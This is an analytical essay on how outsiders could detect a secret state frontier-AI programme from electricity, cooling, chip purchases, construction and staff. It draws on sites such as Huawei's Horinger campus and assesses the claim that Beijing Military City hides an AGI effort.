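One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

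Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, but estimates based on cooling equipment can be badly wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Visible cooling equipment can therefore be a poor guide to power use even when nobody is hiding anything, though Epoch AI expects designs like Amazon's to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

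American permits help outsiders assess sites like these, because operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators and the application gives the generators' number and size. Other countries may publish no such documents. Interpreting satellite images also takes skill that outsiders can't easily check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain the image analysis in detail, while SemiAnalysis, a research company, sells its rival model privately.

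On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's working AI computing, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%. More than half may be missing, most of it presumably in ordinary commercial sites that nobody has measured yet, so a site's absence from the database is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

### Chip purchases

A state can disguise a building more easily than it can make advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than people, and argues that states could verify the halt because frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips more than data centres, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

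Purchases can reveal sites much too small to detect from their electricity use or cooling. The Decoder reports that Bloomberg found plans for 39 data centres in the Chinese regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, which together would use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips restricted by American export controls. That averages about 3,000 chips, or 4 megawatts, per site. But the documents didn't show how the owners would get the chips, so they are evidence of a plan, not of a working data centre.

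An analyst can also apply the residual method to chips, by subtracting those in known data centres from those a country has bought, but neither number is accurate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign companies at the equivalent of more than 460,000 H100s, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. That range is 175,000 wide, more than twice what Huawei has at Horinger. The count also excludes smuggled chips and those made in China.

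Chip supply limits how much computing power a state can hide. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which China struggles to make. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, and 11% of that would be 165,000 to 220,000 chips. The shortage limits China's total more than it limits any one secret site, because a government could put half of those chips in one place and still leave plenty for other users.

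### Construction at Horinger

Free satellite images are blurry but can show cleared land and new roofs within days or weeks. Analysts buy sharper images to see the equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, combines seven sharp images with company and government statements to reconstruct how one site grew.

Builders began clearing the land on 8 October 2023, after an official ceremony. By 11 June 2025 the first building was complete, and satellite images showed that it was running because some of its fans had the coloured smears that moving blades leave. In March 2026 the analysts saw water vapour above that building's cooling towers but none above a second building next to it, which still had a crane over it. By 12 May the second building's fans were turning too, and cars were parked outside. A third building was running by 18 August.

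The first building thus took 20 months from cleared land to operation. A large secret site would probably be visible to commercial satellites for at least that long before it did any useful work, unless the state used existing buildings or built underground. Governments can detect underground construction with geophysical methods, but Scher and Thiergart note that these may not distinguish a data centre from other underground structures.

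By August the site had an estimated 170 megawatts of computers, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. If the estimate could be off by the usual factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true power could be about 120 to 240 megawatts. On these figures, Huawei's chips need roughly 40% more electricity than H100s for the same computing, which makes a Chinese site that uses them more conspicuous than an American one with the same computing capacity. The building after next, due in 2028, should need even more electricity per unit of computing.

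Epoch AI also gives a cost of $6.4 billion, but that figure can't confirm a budget estimate because it is 170 megawatts multiplied by a standard price per watt, which is the same for every type of chip. The CIA had the same trouble with Soviet submarines, which it could count much more accurately than it could price. If Chinese data centres cost half as much as Epoch AI assumes, $56 billion should have paid for 17 or 18 data centres like Horinger rather than nine.

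Horinger was never a secret, so it tests how well outsiders can measure a site, not whether they can find one. Even the forecast that a fourth building would open in December 2026 is based on a local government announcement about its completion.

### Staff and informants

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, an American research organisation, describe six "largely independent" ways to verify an AI agreement. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. They treat satellite images and open sources as useful extras.

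Collecting most of this evidence requires the suspected state to admit inspectors or let its staff talk to them. Spying doesn't require that cooperation, but it is a job for governments, so outside analysts looking for a secret programme must rely mainly on supplementary evidence and leaks.

The chance of a leak depends partly on how many people know about the programme. Published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each person had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 25% for a team the size of GPT-4's and 71% for one the size of Gemini's. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and a state could lower the chance of a leak by choosing loyal people and watching them closely.

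Even Gemini's team is only about 1% the size of the workforce at the Manhattan Project's sites, which was 120,000 people. The lists leave out construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers, who might notice an unusual customer without knowing what the computers were for. As AI systems take over more of the research, the number of people who understand a project may fall further.

A leak may also reach a rival government but not the public, as happened with the atomic bomb, so a lack of public reports is poor evidence that no rival knows about the programme.

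### Finding a building without finding its user

The owner of a data centre often rents its computers to others, usually under a private contract. Epoch AI identifies Huawei as the owner of the chips at Horinger but names no user. It also has trouble identifying users in the United States, even though it can consult regulatory filings there. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as the site's user but marks this as "speculative".

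A contractor's military ties don't prove that a data centre is for military use either. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) found that at least 88 of 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres had documented ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. Strider sells this kind of intelligence, so it has some interest in finding such ties. Even if they are all real, a company that supplies the army can also supply a purely commercial data centre.

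Knowing who uses a data centre does not reveal what they use it for, because the same chips can train a new model or answer questions from the users of an old one. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to distinguish the two uses from power use alone if a state were trying to deceive the inspectors. An analyst who finds a 170-megawatt building has good evidence of computing capacity, but would need a contract, an internal document or somebody who worked there to show that it houses a secret programme.

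### Whether a frontier programme could stay hidden

The argument against long concealment is that a frontier AI programme is large and has to keep growing. It needs electricity, cooling, chips and staff at the same time, and more of each as rivals improve. Past secret weapons projects could stay the same size for years and still succeed, but an AI programme that did so would soon fall behind.

A state could conceal its computers by using an industrial site that already draws a lot of power, building underground, spreading the work over many small sites or relying on a private company. Scher and Thiergart take the use of many small sites seriously because developers are getting better at training one model in several places at once. Google has already trained Gemini models across multiple data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could hide a group of 5,000 chips fairly easily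 if it already had them.

Small sites are individually harder to find, but a programme needs more of them. If each site independently has a 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of 20 is exposed is 64%. At 5,000 H100s per site, those 20 would hold 100,000, which is no longer frontier scale. A gigawatt of H100s would fill more than 140 sites, and exposure of at least one would be almost certain. Newer chips would reduce the number of sites, and an outsider who found one might see only a small, unremarkable data centre with nothing to connect it to the others.

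A hidden programme run with a private partner is harder to rule out, because the partner's data centre can be large, well known and fully visible. None of the physical evidence would change when a government became the customer. A state therefore seems unlikely to hide a new, purpose-built frontier site for long, but hiding who uses an existing one seems quite feasible, at least until someone discloses it.

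### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose an analyst watches electricity, cooling, chip purchases, construction and staff, and each has a 30% chance of revealing a hidden programme over the programme's lifetime. If the five are independent, the chance that none reveals it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one does is about 83%.

The 30% is only illustrative, and the assumption that the channels are independent is more doubtful. An analyst usually has to locate a site before measuring its cooling or following its construction, so if the site isn't found, several channels fail together. A state that is good at hiding chip purchases is probably also good at vetting staff.

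| Assumption | Chance that at least one channel detects the programme |
|---|---|
| Five independent channels | 83% |
| Half of programmes hide well (10% per channel) and half badly (50%) | 69% |
| Electricity, cooling and construction succeed or fail together | 66% |
| All five channels succeed or fail together | 30% |

In every row, a single channel still has an average detection chance of 30%.

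False alarms matter as much as missed detections. If each channel also has a 10% chance of raising an alarm when there is no secret programme, five independent channels will produce at least one false alarm 41% of the time. An analyst who initially put the chance of a programme at 10% should raise that estimate to only about 18% after at least one channel raises an alarm. Requiring alarms from at least two channels would cut the false alarm rate to 8% and raise the analyst's estimate to 39%, but it would also lower the chance of detecting a real programme from 83% to 47%.

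### The claim about Beijing Military City

In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China was building a huge military complex about 30 km south-west of Beijing, which American intelligence expected to become a wartime command centre (summarised in AsiaNews, 2025). Some have since suggested that the site could hide a secret AI programme, an idea that seems to have started with Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could hide a data centre for building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. He probably wrote the post after 14 August, because it mentions that he discussed the site on a podcast from that date (War on the Rocks, *Will Slow and Steady Win the AI Race with China?*, 2025).

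A useful test is to ask what his evidence would look like if he were wrong and the site were only a command centre.

| Webster's evidence | What we would expect from a command centre |
|---|---|
| About 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon | A very large site, if it is to be the main wartime headquarters |
| Signs of underground construction | Bunkers for the country's leaders |
| Heavy security | Guards and a ban on photography |
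| A lake nearby and room to expand | The same lake and the same land |

This evidence would look the same with or without an AI programme, so it should not make anyone more confident that one exists. The command centre explanation also has specific support. A former American intelligence official told the *Financial Times* that the site would probably replace a Cold War complex in the Western Hills, according to Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon*. It is not even certain that the site has underground facilities. Renny Babiarz, a former government imagery analyst, saw "several possible underground facilities" but said that a fuller assessment needed more data, Taiwan News reports.

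Webster acknowledges the main weakness. He searched for signs of large-scale AI computing, as a non-specialist, and found no public evidence of any. He adds that the Communist Party would try to conceal a secret programme. That is true, but if missing evidence never counts against the claim, no failed search could weaken it. Suppose an analyst gives the programme a 2% chance of existing, and thinks a search would find nothing 60% of the time if it existed and 95% of the time if it didn't. Finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 1.3%.

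His argument also depends on the computers being in one place. He says a single huge campus trains models better than scattered sites, because data takes time to travel between sites. If he is right, the campus would need hundreds of megawatts, and at that size electricity and cooling are among the best clues. But if scattered sites can work together, as Scher and Thiergart say, China has less reason to put everything beneath a construction site that American intelligence is already watching.

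Construction apparently began in mid-2024. A data centre built as quickly as the first one at Horinger would have started running in early 2026, though underground work could take longer. Images from late 2026 are therefore a better test than those from 2025. A substation or cooling plant much larger than a headquarters needs would support Webster's claim, as would deliveries of tens of thousands of AI chips.
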